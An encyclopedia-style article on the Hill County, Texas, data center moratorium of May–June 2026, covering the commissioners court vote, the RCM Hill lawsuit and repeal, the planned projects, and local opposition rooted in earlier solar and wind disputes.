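# The Hill County, Texas, data center moratorium of 2026

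## Hill County, its government and the 23-day pause

The Hill County data center moratorium was a temporary halt on new data center construction in a rural Texas county about 55 miles south of Fort Worth. The county's governing body, the commissioners court, adopted it on May 12, 2026, by a vote of three to two. It applied only to land outside city limits and could have run for up to a year. The Texas Tribune reported that it appeared to be the first such moratorium by a Texas county. It lasted 23 days. After a developer, RCM Hill, sued and warned that the county could owe more than $100 million, all five members of the court voted to repeal it.

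| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| May 12, 2026 | The commissioners court adopts the pause, 3-2 |
| May 27, 2026 | RCM Hill sues the county, the county judge and two commissioners in federal court |
| June 4, 2026 | The court repeals the pause, 5-0, and adopts a checklist for developers |
| July 2026 | RCM Hill withdraws the suit, and the county pays $100,000 for its attorney fees |

Some press accounts understate the length of the pause. In The Texas Tribune's story on the repeal, Taylor Goldenstein wrote that commissioners ended it "just two weeks" after passing it, but it lasted 23 days. Two weeks is closer to the gap between the vote and the lawsuit, which was 15 days. FOX 26 Houston's *Texas county lifts data center moratorium amid pressure from developer lawsuit* (2026) accurately gives the length as "less than a month". The Tribune story also places the suit in Austin, but RCM Hill's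 *Plaintiff's Original Complaint* (2026) was filed in the Waco Division of the federal court for the Western District of Texas.

The lawsuit was still going forward two weeks after the repeal, according to *federal suit moves forward despite county reversal* (2026) in the Lakelander, a local newspaper. The developer later dropped the suit, the Waco television station KXXV reported in *data center developer drops lawsuit after u turn by hill county*. In that story, Brassell, the county judge, said the $100,000 would come from a contingency fund and would not reduce services for residents.

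### The county

Hill County has 959 square miles of land. It lies south of Johnson and Ellis counties and north of McLennan County, which contains Waco. The 2020 census counted 35,874 people, and the Census Bureau's estimate for 2025 is 39,503. That is a rise of about 10 percent in five years, after growth of only 2 percent in the previous decade. The county still has fewer people than in 1910, when the census counted 46,760. USAFacts' *How many people live in Hill County, TX?* ranks it 81st among Texas counties by population, with 0.12 percent of the state's residents.

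Hillsboro, the county seat and largest city, had 8,221 people in 2020. It lies on Interstate 35, near where the highway splits into branches to Dallas and Fort Worth, and draws shoppers from the highway and the rest of the county. More than three-quarters of the county's residents live in areas the census classes as rural, so the headline of Bloomberg's *Dallas Exurb Hits Pause on Data Centers in Rare Texas Rebuke* (2026) makes the county sound more suburban than it is.

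Farming built the local economy. The Heart of Texas Council of Governments (HOTCOG), a planning body for the region around Waco, credits fertile soil and an "ample water supply" for that history in its profile *Hill County*, which also promotes the Hillsboro Industrial Park to manufacturers. But long-term water supply was among the main worries of the residents who spoke before the May 12 vote. Solar farms have also spread, and one resident told the commissioners that solar panels had reached one side of a property and a data center now threatened another side.

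The median household income is $64,591, according to SimpleMaps' *Hill County TX United States*, which draws on the Census Bureau's 2024 American Community Survey. The average commute is 32 minutes, so a fair number of residents probably work some distance from home.

RCM Hill's complaint names three of the electric companies that would help connect a large data center in Hill County. Lone Star Transmission was the lead company for the high-voltage side of the developer's project, and Brazos Electric Power Cooperative approved construction of the equipment that would join the site to the grid. The developer dealt with Brazos through Hilco Electric Cooperative, a local utility, and paid Hilco a $100,000 deposit.

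### The commissioners court

A commissioners court is the board that runs a Texas county, and it does not act as a court of law in that role. According to Hill County's *Commissioners' Court* page, the state constitution establishes it as the county's governing body, and its five members serve four-year terms. Voters across the county elect the county judge, who presides, and each of the four commissioners represents a precinct with about a quarter of the population. The county judge also has a vote, and on May 12 the judge decided the matter by breaking a two-two tie among the commissioners.

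Much of the court's ordinary business concerns roads, the subdivision of land and deals with companies. Lakelander's *court appoints replacement for resigning jp* (2024) shows how little leverage the county had over industry before the pause. A company wanted a tax abatement, an agreement by which the county forgoes part of a project's property tax for some years. Hill County used abatements to get companies to sign road use agreements, which protect county roads from damage and which it could not easily demand. Commissioner Jim Holcomb objected that only about a third of one county road would serve the project. "We're losing money on that deal," he said. Another commissioner moved to approve the abatement, but the motion died for lack of a second.

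The county judge in 2026 was Shane Brassell. Hillsboro Chamber's *Hill County Judge Shane Brassell* describes him as an Army veteran of the Iraq War and former sheriff's deputy who served as a justice of the peace from 2015, then briefly as captain of the county jail. His ceremonial investiture was in April 2025. His predecessor, Justin Lewis, had held the office for more than 18 years before Governor Greg Abbott appointed him to a district court.

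Holcomb, of Precinct 1, proposed the moratorium, and Larry Crumpton, of Precinct 2, cast the second vote for it. Crumpton has been a commissioner since 2015 and had just won his March 2026 primary with 81 percent of the vote, according to Lakelander's *hill county voters favor most incumbents* (2026).

Scotty Hawkins of Precinct 3 and Martin Lake of Precinct 4 voted no. Lakelander reported from the meeting that Hawkins also wanted to stop data centers but did not believe the moratorium was legal. The county attorney, David Holmes, had told the court that it lacked the power to impose one and predicted litigation. Crumpton later said that Hawkins and Lake had voted no to protect the county.

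Both opponents of the pause were soon on their way out, but this should not be read as punishment for their votes. Lake had already lost his primary in March, ten weeks before the moratorium came up. Allan Awtrey won the runoff for the seat on May 26 with about 73 percent of the vote and had no Democratic opponent in November, so Lakelander's *pct 4 commissioner runoff statewide races decided* (2026) reported that he would take office in the new year. Hawkins resigned with two years left in his term, at the June 4 meeting that repealed the pause. He gave no reason and was to keep his duties until a successor was in place, according to Lakelander's *pct 3 commissioners resignation accepted* (2026).

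On June 4, Lake moved to rescind the pause and Hawkins seconded. The three members who had passed it joined them. In Lakelander's *county rescinds data center moratorium* (2026), Crumpton said, "We tried," and he and Holcomb both gave the county's exposure to liability as their reason.

Party does not explain the split. Hill County gave the Republican presidential candidate about 82 percent of its vote in 2024. Brassell told the May 12 meeting that state legislators had raised concerns with him about private property rights and had pointed out that Governor Abbott and President Donald Trump, both Republicans, were pushing for data center construction. He voted for the pause anyway, and said for the record that he did not want data centers in the county.

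### Land outside the cities

The pause applied to the county's unincorporated areas, the land outside city limits. Texas cities can use zoning to decide what kinds of buildings are allowed where and to reject projects that do not fit. Counties in the state generally lack that power and typically cannot block a development, though they have authority over matters such as roads, drainage, floodplains and the division of land into lots.

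Hill County had few rules of its own, even by that standard. RCM Hill asked the county what approvals its site would need. Brassell replied in a signed letter, quoted in RCM Hill's complaint, that the county had no zoning plan and did not require building permits. The only permit mentioned in the letter was for septic systems.

Developers also did not have to tell the county they were coming. Brassell knew of at least eight data centers in the works when the court voted, but he had learned of them by word of mouth, as people talked about farmers who had sold their land. He said the scale of the interest became clear to him only after the moratorium appeared on the court's agenda and companies began calling to oppose it.

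This pattern is statewide. *The 8 data centers that could transform one Texas county* (Martinez, Tauber and colleagues, 2026) reports that The Texas Tribune counted at least 248 planned data centers in Texas, nearly half of them in unincorporated areas. Among existing data centers the share is 12 percent, according to Goldenstein's account of the same analysis. The industry is therefore moving towards land where local government has the least say over it. Some of that is surely a search for space, since a site of several hundred acres is hard to find inside a city, and the figures alone cannot separate that motive from the appeal of light regulation. Holcomb had no doubt that light regulation was a draw. He told the court that data center companies had "found a sweet spot" of limited regulation and were arriving faster than the county could keep up.

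The line between city and county still matters around Hillsboro. *Hillsboro Economic Development Corp. provides data center update* (Belefanti, 2026) reported in July that the city's development corporation was looking to amend local ordinances because of data centers. Such ordinances are mostly useful inside the city. In November the city disclosed that another company was considering a property near Hillsboro. KXXV's *New data center project being explored near Hillsboro* (2026) reported that the site is outside the city limits.

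### Why data centers came to farmland

A data center is a building or campus full of computers that store and process data for users elsewhere, along with the equipment that powers and cools them. For years, most data centers hosted websites, company records and online services, and a large one might draw tens of megawatts.

Artificial intelligence has increased the scale of data centers. To train a large AI model, a company runs many thousands of specialized chips together as if they were one machine. The chips constantly exchange results, so the company has a strong reason to keep them close together on one site. Answering users' requests also takes large numbers of similar chips. An advanced chip can draw a kilowatt or more, about as much as a small electric heater, and nearly all of that power turns into heat that the cooling system must remove.

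Developers state how much power a data center can draw at once in megawatts (MW), or millions of watts. By a common rule of thumb, one megawatt supplies about 250 Texas homes when grid demand peaks, and more in mild weather. RCM Hill planned a 1,235 MW data center, which by that rule could draw as much power as roughly 300,000 homes at peak demand. Hill County had 13,729 households at the last census.

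Few places can deliver that much power, so developers look to the countryside. High-voltage transmission lines, which carry electricity in bulk between regions, cross a good deal of open land, and a site close to one needs only a short connection. Gas pipelines matter because a data center can burn gas in its own power plant, either as backup or to start work before the grid is ready to serve it. Hill County saw data centers and power plants as linked, and its pause covered both, as Lee (2026) reported in *Texas county passes 1-year data center construction ban*.

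According to its complaint, RCM Hill sent its first questionnaire about electrical load to Lone Star Transmission in January 2025 and signed its first land contract three months later. The company says it spent nearly $1 million over about 16 months on land contracts, power studies and deposits, and surveys of features such as wetlands, water, fiber-optic cable and gas.

RCM Hill agreed to pay more than $80 million for just over 800 acres, or roughly $100,000 an acre. The county appraisal district valued most of that land at $7,100 an acre. RCM Hill had an interest in stressing the difference, since it was claiming that the pause had wiped out the value of its contracts, and it would owe the $80 million only if it completed the purchases. But the lower figure is the appraisal district's own, and an offer of about fourteen times the appraised value largely explains why landowners sign.

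Such land is worth the price because of the prospect of a grid connection, which in most of Texas depends on the grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT). ERCOT studies whether the grid can serve a very large new user and which lines would need upgrades first. In 2026 it was preparing a one-time joint study of many such users, called Batch Zero, to decide who would get capacity. To stay eligible, a developer had to attest that it held every discretionary approval local government required, meaning any permission officials could refuse. Hill County had required none, and RCM Hill called Brassell's letter on this "critical" to its choice of the site.

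## The data center projects planned in the county

Public records and news reports identify four developers with projects in Hill County in May 2026. In 2025, residents near the city of Abbott also fought a proposal that may have been a fifth project. Brassell believed at least eight data centers were in development. The moratorium applied to only two of the four identified projects, because Nexus had already started building and Provident's site was inside Hillsboro.

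| Project | Land | Power | Water | Stage in May 2026 | Did the pause apply? | Latest known status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nexus, near Hubbard | About 2,000 acres | Up to 600 MW from its own plant | Rainwater, treated wastewater, backup well | First building under construction | No | Two buildings under construction (August 2026) |
| Provident, Hillsboro | About 300 acres | Not known | City water, under study | Land under contract, talks with the city | No | Provident has withdrawn (November 2026) |
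| Project Aquila, RCM Hill | Over 800 acres | 1,235 MW from the grid | Not known | Land under contract, no construction | Yes | Uncertain |
| Abbott Land Holdings, near county road HCR 3106 | 270 acres | Not known | Not known | Seeking a waiver from the pause | Yes | Not known since the repeal |
| Proposal near Abbott | Over 500 acres | Not known | Not known | Silent since a first meeting with the county | Yes, if still alive | Not known |
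| Unnamed company, outside Hillsboro | Not known | Not known | Not known | Not yet public | No, the pause was over | Looking at a property (November 2026) |

### The Nexus campus near Hubbard

The Nexus Data Centers project is the furthest along. Nexus, which is backed by the private equity firm Transition Equity Partners, announced its campus outside Hubbard in November 2025 and began preparing the site that month. According to Lakelander's February 2026 report on a county hearing, Nexus planned four data center buildings of 400,000 square feet each on about 2,000 acres between Highway 171 and County Road 3369, with a power plant to run them.

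The acreage of the Nexus site is uncertain, and the county evidently had trouble learning the size of even this, its best-known project. KXXV's *Nexus Data Center withdraws tax break agreement* reports Brassell as saying that Nexus first told the county it had bought 400 acres and later corrected that to about 3,000. Most other accounts use 2,000.

The buildings also appear to be larger than Nexus first described. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2026), a state registration, lists the first at 491,378 square feet, with an estimated cost of $400 million, a start date of January 6, 2026, and a completion date of October 29, 2027. Nexus registered a second building of the same size and estimated cost, with a start date of June 30, 2026, and a completion date of January 5, 2028. Nexus has spoken of investing billions of dollars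 in the county. Four buildings at $400 million each would cost $1.6 billion, so the planned investment probably also includes the power plant, the computers, or both.

The campus would have up to 600 MW of capacity, about half as much as Project Aquila. Its power supply would be "behind the meter", meaning a plant on the site would feed the data center directly, without drawing on the public grid. Nexus Data Centers says this removes its reliance on the grid and avoids adding strain for nearby communities. The company should also not need to wait for ERCOT to allot it capacity, which was a major worry for RCM Hill.

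The plant would burn natural gas. It is unclear whether it had all its permits in early 2026. At the February hearing, Nexus said that the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality, the state's environmental regulator, had issued permits for it. But Data Center Map's *Nexus Hubbard Campus* mentions only applications for turbines and backup diesel generators, and Baxtel's *Nexus* lists the air permit as pending. Trade directories like these can be slow to update, so they are weak evidence against the company's statement.

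Nexus plans to rely mainly on rain for water. Jerry Schafer, its director of regulatory affairs, told a town hall in November 2025 that the site would capture 2 billion gallons a year in retention ponds. Over 2,000 acres, that would take almost 37 inches of rain, roughly all that falls there in a normal year, with none lost to the soil or evaporation. The company also has an agreement to take up to 100,000 gallons a day of treated wastewater from Hubbard, or about 37 million gallons a year. A well approved by the Prairielands Groundwater Conservation District would serve as a backup. According to Data Center Map, Nexus also intends to use equipment from AirJoule Technologies to extract water using the data center's waste heat.

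The moratorium did not stop any of this work, because it exempted projects already under construction. Nexus had not started the second building when the commissioners voted, which could have raised the question of whether work on one building exempted the rest of a campus. Nobody had to decide that, because the second building's start date came 26 days after the repeal.

Nexus also kept its financing. The investment firm Eagle Point made the second of two secured loans to a Nexus subsidiary in March 2026, two months before the pause. w.media's *Eagle Point loan greenlights first phase of Nexus’ hyperscale campus* described both buildings as under construction in August.

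### The reinvestment zone and the failed tax deal

Before a Texas county can consider a tax abatement for a company, it has to create a reinvestment zone covering the land. The zone doesn't lower anyone's taxes on its own. The county must still negotiate an abatement agreement, hold a public hearing on it and approve it.

The commissioners court approved a reinvestment zone for the Nexus site on February 10, 2026, after a public hearing where residents asked about water, noise, jobs and the loss of the rural landscape. The terms of an abatement were not on the agenda because the two sides were still negotiating them. The court discussed the negotiations in closed session that day but took no action on them.

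Nexus wanted a ten-year "payment in lieu of taxes" agreement, under which a company makes agreed payments instead of paying its ordinary property tax bill. Megan Claydon, a senior vice president at Nexus, argued at the November town hall that this would make the payments predictable for both the company and the county. She said it was "not a free ride" and that Nexus was not seeking incentives from any other local body.

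Talks were continuing when the court met on February 24, according to Lakelander's March 2026 report. Linda Polley, a resident, urged the commissioners that day to reconsider giving any incentives to wind, solar and data center projects. On April 7, Brassell announced that Nexus had "walked away from the negotiating table" and would not seek an abatement from the county. The company gave no reason. In Lakelander's April 2026 report, Brassell speculated that the county's negotiating tactics might have been responsible, but said he was not sure.

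The county never granted an abatement. This was a partial win for residents who had opposed the tax break, but Nexus went ahead with the campus anyway. Holcomb told KXXV that he had "mixed emotions". He said the county had hoped to use the agreement to reduce the effects on surrounding communities and bring in money for taxpayers, and that there were many unknowns about how the project would affect the county's tax rates.

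His disappointment makes sense because the county had little else to bargain with, especially since Nexus already owned the land. Five weeks before the vote on Holcomb's moratorium, the county lost its chance to ask for conditions in return for an abatement.

### Provident's site in Hillsboro

Provident Data Centers, a Dallas developer, wanted to build on about 300 acres in north Hillsboro. It was the only Hill County project that The Texas Tribune named as a cause of local concern in its report on the May 12 vote. But the moratorium could not affect the project, because the land was inside the city limits.

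Hillsboro had much more control over Provident than the county had over Nexus or RCM Hill. The city's economic development corporation owned the land, and the data center would need water from the city. The city also had zoning powers, although the site was already zoned for heavy industry. *Hillsboro Provident Data Center Project*, a timeline on the city's website, shows in unusual detail how such a project develops.

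The development corporation, together with neighboring private owners, had first tried to market the land for warehouses and distribution. One prospect spent about a year on a deal that collapsed. In spring 2024 a real estate developer, Brian Glaser, asked the city manager, Megan Henderson, about 1,000 acres for housing. Henderson replied that there was probably not enough water. Glaser raised the possibility of a data center and introduced Provident that summer. In September 2024 the corporation agreed to sell Provident the 300 acres. The contract gave the company a long time to investigate the site before completing the purchase.

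Provident presented its idea to the Hillsboro City Council in an open session on March 4, 2025. The council unanimously gave conditional consent to a municipal management district, a special body that could have paid for the infrastructure. The city says this consent was not approval of the data center itself. The development corporation, which had to be the applicant because it owned the land, later applied for the district. The plan was to withdraw the application if the city and Provident did not reach a deal.

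Water remained the main difficulty. In summer 2025 Provident's engineers estimated that a campus of 12 water-cooled buildings would use an average of 960,000 gallons a day, or 350 million gallons a year. Henderson told them the city could not supply that much. The engineers answered that data center designs vary enormously and that they could choose one to fit the supply. The first estimate for air cooling was 150 million gallons a year, less than half as much. By the end of August the two sides had ruled out water cooling and raised the upper estimate for air cooling to 175 million gallons a year.

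They then took almost ten months to commission a study of whether the city could supply even that. Henderson requested a proposal from the city's engineers in October 2025 and sent it to Provident's engineers in November. They approved it on June 10, 2026. By then the county had passed and repealed its pause. Hillsboro had also held a public hearing on the project on April 28, which the city announced in *Community Forum*.

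The project's power supply was also unsettled. Provident had committed in February 2025 to exploring its options for electricity, and Baxtel's *Provident* puts the site about 2.5 miles from a substation owned by the utility Oncor. A nearby substation makes a connection easier to build, but it may not have power to spare.

Provident has since pulled out. KXXV's *Proposed Provident data center pulls out of Hillsboro deal* (2026) reported the withdrawal in mid-November, but the city had already said in August that the company no longer had the land under contract. The city's timeline is therefore out of date where it describes a contract running through November 2026.

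### Project Aquila

RCM Hill's Project Aquila would be the county's largest data center project by power. RCM Hill prepares land suited to data centers, and it was still looking for a company to occupy the campus or develop it further. It says several large data center operators had shown interest before the pause, but it had not announced a tenant.

The site consists of four adjoining tracts with four different owners. RCM Hill signed contracts to buy them between April 2025 and January 2026 but had not completed the purchases when the county adopted the moratorium. It had not begun construction either, so the moratorium applied in full. On the day of the vote, the company learned that ERCOT had approved two technical studies of its grid connection. RCM Hill had also paid for a water study, but the campus's water source is not known.

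KERA News' *Hill County drops data center moratorium after lawsuit, adopts new review requirements* (2026) describes the site as near Hillsboro, though Baxtel lists Hillsboro as about 11 miles from Provident's land. In its complaint, RCM Hill says only that the site is in an unincorporated part of the county and outside any city's extraterritorial jurisdiction, the surrounding land where a city has limited powers.

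The project's current status is unclear. The repeal removed the county's obstacle, and RCM Hill dropped its lawsuit in July, but neither event committed the company to build. ERCOT was due to publish its list of qualifying projects on August 7, but postponed it after Governor Abbott ordered an audit of the projects seeking grid capacity, according to the Holland & Knight law firm's alert *Data Center Industry Responds in Wake of Texas' Dynamic Regulatory Changes* (Warner and Thornton, 2026). The postponement would have delayed even a developer whose paperwork was complete.

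### The sites around Abbott

Two sets of plans are connected to Abbott, a few miles south of Hillsboro, and may be for the same project.

The earlier plan became public on September 9, 2025, when three residents spoke to the commissioners court. One of them, John Gerik, said a real estate broker was in serious negotiations with three landowners over more than 500 acres outside the city limits. The site would surround Gerik's seven acres on three sides. John Blaha told the court he had refused an offer for his land and knew of two other owners who had turned down "staggering amounts of money", Lakelander reported. None of the speakers named the company behind the offers. In February 2026, Brassell mentioned a proposal in the Abbott area and said the county had not heard from the company since an initial meeting.

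The later plan came from Abbott Land Holdings, LLC, which asked for a waiver from the moratorium for 270 acres near HCR 3106, a county road. The commissioners had a waiver on their May 29 agenda, but KXXV reported that Brassell postponed the discussion. The court took up the company's request on June 4 but took no action, because it had just repealed the moratorium and the company no longer needed a waiver.

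The 270 acres may be what remained of the 500 after some owners refused to sell. The company's name and the timing fit, but Lakelander did not connect the two in its report on the waiver or identify the landowners or the broker. It also called the later plan simply a "project". The moratorium covered power plants and large battery sites as well as data centers, so the project may not be a data center.

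Alternatively, the September proposal that worried Abbott residents could have been an early stage of Project Aquila, since RCM Hill was signing up landowners in the county throughout the second half of 2025. Baxtel's distances are consistent with a site in that part of the county, but they would fit other places too. Without land records that tie a buyer to each tract, it is safest to list the proposal separately and not count it as a confirmed fifth project.

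### Where the figure of eight comes from

The count of at least eight comes from Brassell, who based it on talk of farmers selling their land and never published a list. Some later accounts changed the number's meaning. Lee, for example, wrote of "as many as eight" planned data centers, which turns Brassell's minimum into a maximum.

The figure had risen from two to eight in three months. At the hearing on February 10, Brassell said the only data center projects he knew of were Nexus, which was active, and the Abbott proposal. He did not mention Provident, which had appeared before the Hillsboro council 11 months earlier, or RCM Hill, which had by then signed all four of its land contracts. Some of the increase therefore reflects projects that already existed. New interest may also account for some of it, since Bloomberg reported that several builders had approached the county in the weeks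 before the vote.

Word-of-mouth counts of the projects can be too high or too low. Project Aquila involved four landowners, so a person who heard about each sale separately could mistake it for several projects. Projects are also easy to miss. Texas does not publicly track data center development, and developers often buy land through companies whose names don't reveal their purpose, according to The Texas Tribune's August 2026 guide to finding information about data centers. "RCM Hill" and "Abbott Land Holdings" are examples of such names.

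At most five of Brassell's eight projects can be matched to known proposals: the four with named developers and the one near Abbott, if it was separate. He may not have counted Provident's project, because Provident was buying from a public corporation inside a city, which does not fit his description of farmers selling land. Nothing is publicly known about at least three of the eight, assuming all eight were real.

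The number was also out of date within weeks. On the day of the repeal, Brassell told Goldenstein that some of the "less desirable" projects had left the county during the pause and that the county had learned of others. He did not name the projects or give a new total.

Hill County's figure of eight projects is separate from the figure of eight for Hood County, which lies about an hour southwest of Fort Worth and considered a moratorium of its own. The two are easy to confuse because both appear in the Texas Tribune's story on the May 12 vote. The Hood County figure is much better supported. The Tribune reported that developers there had proposed eight data centers covering more than 7,600 acres, and that three of them, all from one developer, could use up to 3,000 MW.

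### The new proposal near Hillsboro

Another project became public on November 18, 2026, as news of Provident's withdrawal was spreading. KXXV reported that a company was looking at a specific property outside the Hillsboro city limits. The city did not name the company but stressed that the proposal was separate from Provident's.

It could be one of the eight that Brassell had heard about in the spring, or a new one. Its location matters more to the county. Provident would have needed land from Hillsboro's development corporation, but a company that buys private land outside the city would not. If that company also finds its own water, it will need little from Hillsboro, and the county will do most of the work of dealing with it.

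## How local opposition formed

Hill County residents began objecting to data centers in September 2025. Some of them had already spent years fighting solar and wind farms, mostly without success. They took similar complaints about all three to the commissioners court.

### The solar and wind disputes

In April 2022, two residents from the Penelope area in eastern Hill County told the court that solar projects were spreading out of control. One already had wind turbines, power lines and solar panels on different sides of his property. He wanted development suspended until there was more research and community input, which is close to what Holcomb proposed four years later. A member of Abbott's volunteer fire department said the department had repeatedly asked for training in fighting fires at energy sites but had not received it.

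The court responded by cutting the average tax abatement that the largest projects could get over ten years from 52 percent to 32 percent, according to the Lakelander's *County reduces tax breaks offered for energy projects* (2022). Justin Lewis, the county judge at the time, said the abatements were meant to get energy companies to sign contracts with the county, not to attract the companies.

Residents challenged that approach in May 2023, when Ash Creek Solar planned a $477 million solar farm on about 2,800 acres near Penelope. More than 200 people had signed a petition against the project when it went before the local school board, but the board still gave the company a tax agreement. Lewis thought the board's decision had settled the matter. In KXXV's *Hill County commissioners to host public hearing on new solar panel farm*, he said the county accounted for only 15 to 17 percent of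 such a company's tax bill. Jeff Nors, who lives on a family farm near Penelope, replied at the hearing that solar companies were coming anyway and needed no incentive. John Blaha of Abbott said that counties had stopped solar projects in the past by refusing abatements.

The court approved Ash Creek's reinvestment zone by three votes to two, as the Lakelander reported in *Commissioners hear opposition to solar projects at public hearings* (2023). Holcomb and Hawkins voted no. Crumpton voted yes, but said he did so only to get a road agreement. Lewis said that, because of residents' comments, the county's agreements would also require setbacks and a screen of plants.

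Blaha returned in January 2024 to oppose Hubbard Wind II, a plan for up to 108 turbines. He told commissioners they could "set boundaries and fees" and make the county too expensive for developers. Seven residents spoke, but the court voted 3-1 to go ahead with the reinvestment zones. Holcomb cast the only no vote (Lakelander, *Second Hubbard wind project draws opposition*, 2024). In January 2026, he also opposed changes to an existing solar and battery tax abatement (Lakelander, *Court approves changes to tax abatement agreement*, 2026). Opponents of data centers therefore had an ally on the court before most of the projects became public.

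### From Abbott to Hubbard

On September 9, 2025, Blaha and two other Abbott residents, John Gerik and Denton Tucker, made the first known protest to the court about a data center. Gerik had already consulted neighbors, attorneys and county officials about the 500-acre proposal beside his home. They told him nothing could stop it. He asked the court to tell developers that residents would not welcome them. Tucker, who had moved to the area in 2018 to raise a family in the country, called the proposal "a complete shock".

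Blaha had already opposed the proposal without the county's help by refusing to sell when Frasier Cole of Dallas approached him. "In my own little way, I stopped them," he said, according to the Lakelander. Refusing to sell only works if enough neighbors do the same, and some were already negotiating. The men spoke in open forum, where the court cannot act on what speakers raise, so they left without a decision. Little was later heard of the proposal, but nobody has established whether the refusals were the reason.

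Nexus drew a larger response. About 250 people attended its town hall in Hubbard in November 2025, where recording was not allowed. At the February 10 hearing on the reinvestment zone, Amy Teal of Whitney, at the other end of the county, asked why recording had been banned. She wanted the court to wait for a public meeting that people could record. A Nexus representative said he did not know who had asked for the ban and that the company had been accessible. The court approved the zone that day.

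Teal returned on February 24 with Linda Polley and Jeff Mashburn to object to the abatement talks. She argued that if Nexus would build without a tax break, the county had no reason to offer one. She also asked for a well-publicized hearing at a time when working people could attend, since regular court meetings began at 8:30 on Tuesday mornings. Mashburn, who had worked in wind and solar and on data centers for an engineering firm, complained that once a county creates a reinvestment zone, negotiations move into closed session. Polley, whose family had owned land in the county for generations, praised Holcomb as the commissioner who understood the damage, the Lakelander reported. The commissioners then discussed Nexus in closed session and took no action.

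On April 7, Nexus gave up on an abatement, which was the outcome these residents had asked for. But Polley, whose name KXXV spells "Pauley", told the station she was still worried about what the noise would do to people living perhaps two miles away.

The withdrawal also had a drawback for the county. Freestone County, to the east, faced the same problem in June when the developer CyrusOne withdrew its request for a tax abatement. County Judge Lloyd Lane told residents, "We can't hold them to anything," according to the Freestone County Times' *CyrusOne rescinds tax abatement request, commissioners hear concerns* (2026).

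### The two votes of April 24

Residents kept coming to meetings throughout April. The court responded at a special meeting on April 24, when it passed a resolution asking the state for help and rescinded its guidelines for tax abatements.

In the resolution, the county asked state lawmakers and agencies for stricter regulation of data centers, more research into their effects on infrastructure, and more authority for counties. The resolution bound neither developers nor the state. A quick answer was unlikely because the Texas Legislature, which holds regular sessions only in odd-numbered years, was not due to meet until January 2027, more than eight months later, unless the governor called a special session. After the May vote, Holcomb also described the moratorium as a request, calling it "a plea for help".

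Rescinding the guidelines had a more immediate effect because the county could not negotiate abatements with any company until it adopted new ones. Under the rescinded guidelines, negotiations for data centers started at a 100 percent abatement, which Brassell called a bad tactic. By comparison, the court had set 32 percent for the largest energy projects in 2022. Brassell also hoped the change would reduce the number of companies contacting him every week.

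But the decision did not let the county stop construction, because a developer willing to pay its full taxes, as Nexus now was, could ignore it. Holmes, the county attorney, explained that companies with existing abatements would still have to keep their commitments. The county also had no control over tax breaks from other bodies. Lake pointed out that data centers were also getting a state sales tax break.

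Brassell's predecessor, Lewis, had argued that the companies were coming anyway, so the county should offer them a little money in return for a contract. Brassell also said "They're coming anyway", but concluded that the county should keep the money. Other county judges had recommended abatements to him as a way to hold companies to local requirements, but he thought Hill County's experience showed that abatements offered little protection. Hawkins had given an example in 2023, when he said a company had damaged a road that its agreement did not cover.

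The commissioners were less certain that the county would gain from taxing data centers in full. Holcomb said such large investments would probably force the county to lower its tax rate, because the state caps revenue growth at 3.5 percent. Residents' taxes would fall, but the county would have no extra money for roads and emergency services as its population grew. Crumpton expected that the county would eventually have to raise taxes again, and he blamed the state for "putting it on us", the Lakelander reported.

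The court did not rule out future abatements. Holcomb wanted any new guidelines to cover fire protection, the removal of old equipment, and road surveys before construction, and to keep Chinese components out of data centers. Brassell said he would like to hold an evening meeting before the court adopted them, which would partly meet Teal's request. A month later, a speaker was still asking the court to hold important meetings after 5:30 p.m., according to the Lakelander's *Court hears moratorium feedback in regular session* (2026).

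Opponents had less success at Hillsboro's city hall a couple of hours after the special meeting. Jennifer Isaacks asked the board of the city's economic development corporation to find an industry that would employ local people, but the board extended Provident's contract by four months, according to KXXV's *Residents attend Hill County data center meetings*.

### A Republican county and property rights

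In a county as Republican as Hill, many opponents of data centers were presumably Republicans themselves, at odds with Governor Abbott and President Trump.

The Republican Party was divided over data centers, and local Republicans who opposed them could find many others in the party who shared their view. The State Republican Executive Committee, which runs the party in Texas, unanimously adopted a resolution on additional data centers on February 7, 2026. Hood County's commissioners reused much of its wording in their *Resolution on the Establishment of Additional Data Centers* (Hood County Commissioners' Court, 2026), which called for a special legislative session. According to The Texas Tribune, the Republican state representative Pat Curry had attended strategy meetings held by opponents of a project in the Waco area.

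Governor Abbott also took a stricter position later. On July 23, ten weeks after the Hill County vote, he praised a developer for abandoning a project that fell short of his standards (*East Texas Data Center Withdraws After Falling Short Of Governor Abbott’s Standards*, Office of the Texas Governor, 2026). FOX 7 Austin reported that he also wanted lawmakers to repeal the industry's sales tax exemptions (*Henderson County data center plans scrapped by developer*). This came too late to help the commissioners in May, when state legislators were still warning Brassell about private property rights.

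Many opponents also believed in property rights, which made the issue difficult for them. In 2024, Melissa Awtrey, who owned 95 acres in Brandon, said of the wind farm that she would not tell other people they couldn't have it, "but I don't want it". She appears to be the "Melissa Awtry" whom KXXV's *Hill County commissioners take no action on data centers* described in June 2026 as a regular at court meetings. Gerik was more concerned about people living next to land that was sold. He said that those "who are not paid millions" would be left with a divided community.

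Holcomb insisted that the moratorium was not meant to impair anyone's right to use their own property, though it would stop some owners from building what they wanted. Brassell argued for local choice. He accepted that some rural counties with plenty of land and few people might welcome data centers. "Let Hill County do what it wants," he said. The state has rarely trusted counties to make such decisions. Robert Paterson, who studies land use at the University of Texas at Austin, told The Texas Tribune that Texas sees counties as "rural toddlers that can't be trusted with full powers".

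### Landowners who sold, and other supporters

The projects depended on local landowners who wanted to sell. The four owners of RCM Hill's site stood to receive an average of about $20 million each. In Hillsboro, a group of private owners known as Y-35 marketed their land alongside the city's development corporation. After their first deal collapsed, their spokesperson, Gwynn Orr, researched other prospects.

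These sellers do not appear in press accounts of the meetings before the vote. Their absence is weak evidence of how many residents favored the projects, because a landowner with a signed contract had little to gain from defending it to angry neighbors. Lewis had acknowledged the social pressure during the solar dispute, when he reminded the crowd that they would still see each other "at Walmart, at church".

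Some residents without land to sell also saw benefits. Patricia Jackson joined dozens of people at a public summit on data centers in Hillsboro on April 16. She was concerned about water but told KXXV that tax revenue and new jobs would be "on the plus side" (*Local residents turn out for Hillsboro Data Center Summit*).

Go Hillsboro, a nonprofit whose members include the city, the chamber of commerce, local schools and businesses, hosted the summit. The organizers took questions in advance and allowed none from the floor, according to the Lakelander's *Data center summit Thursday in Hillsboro* (2026). Jessica Trew, who runs the city's development corporation, called the speakers neutral because none had a project in the county. But one worked for the governor's economic development office, which recruits businesses to Texas.

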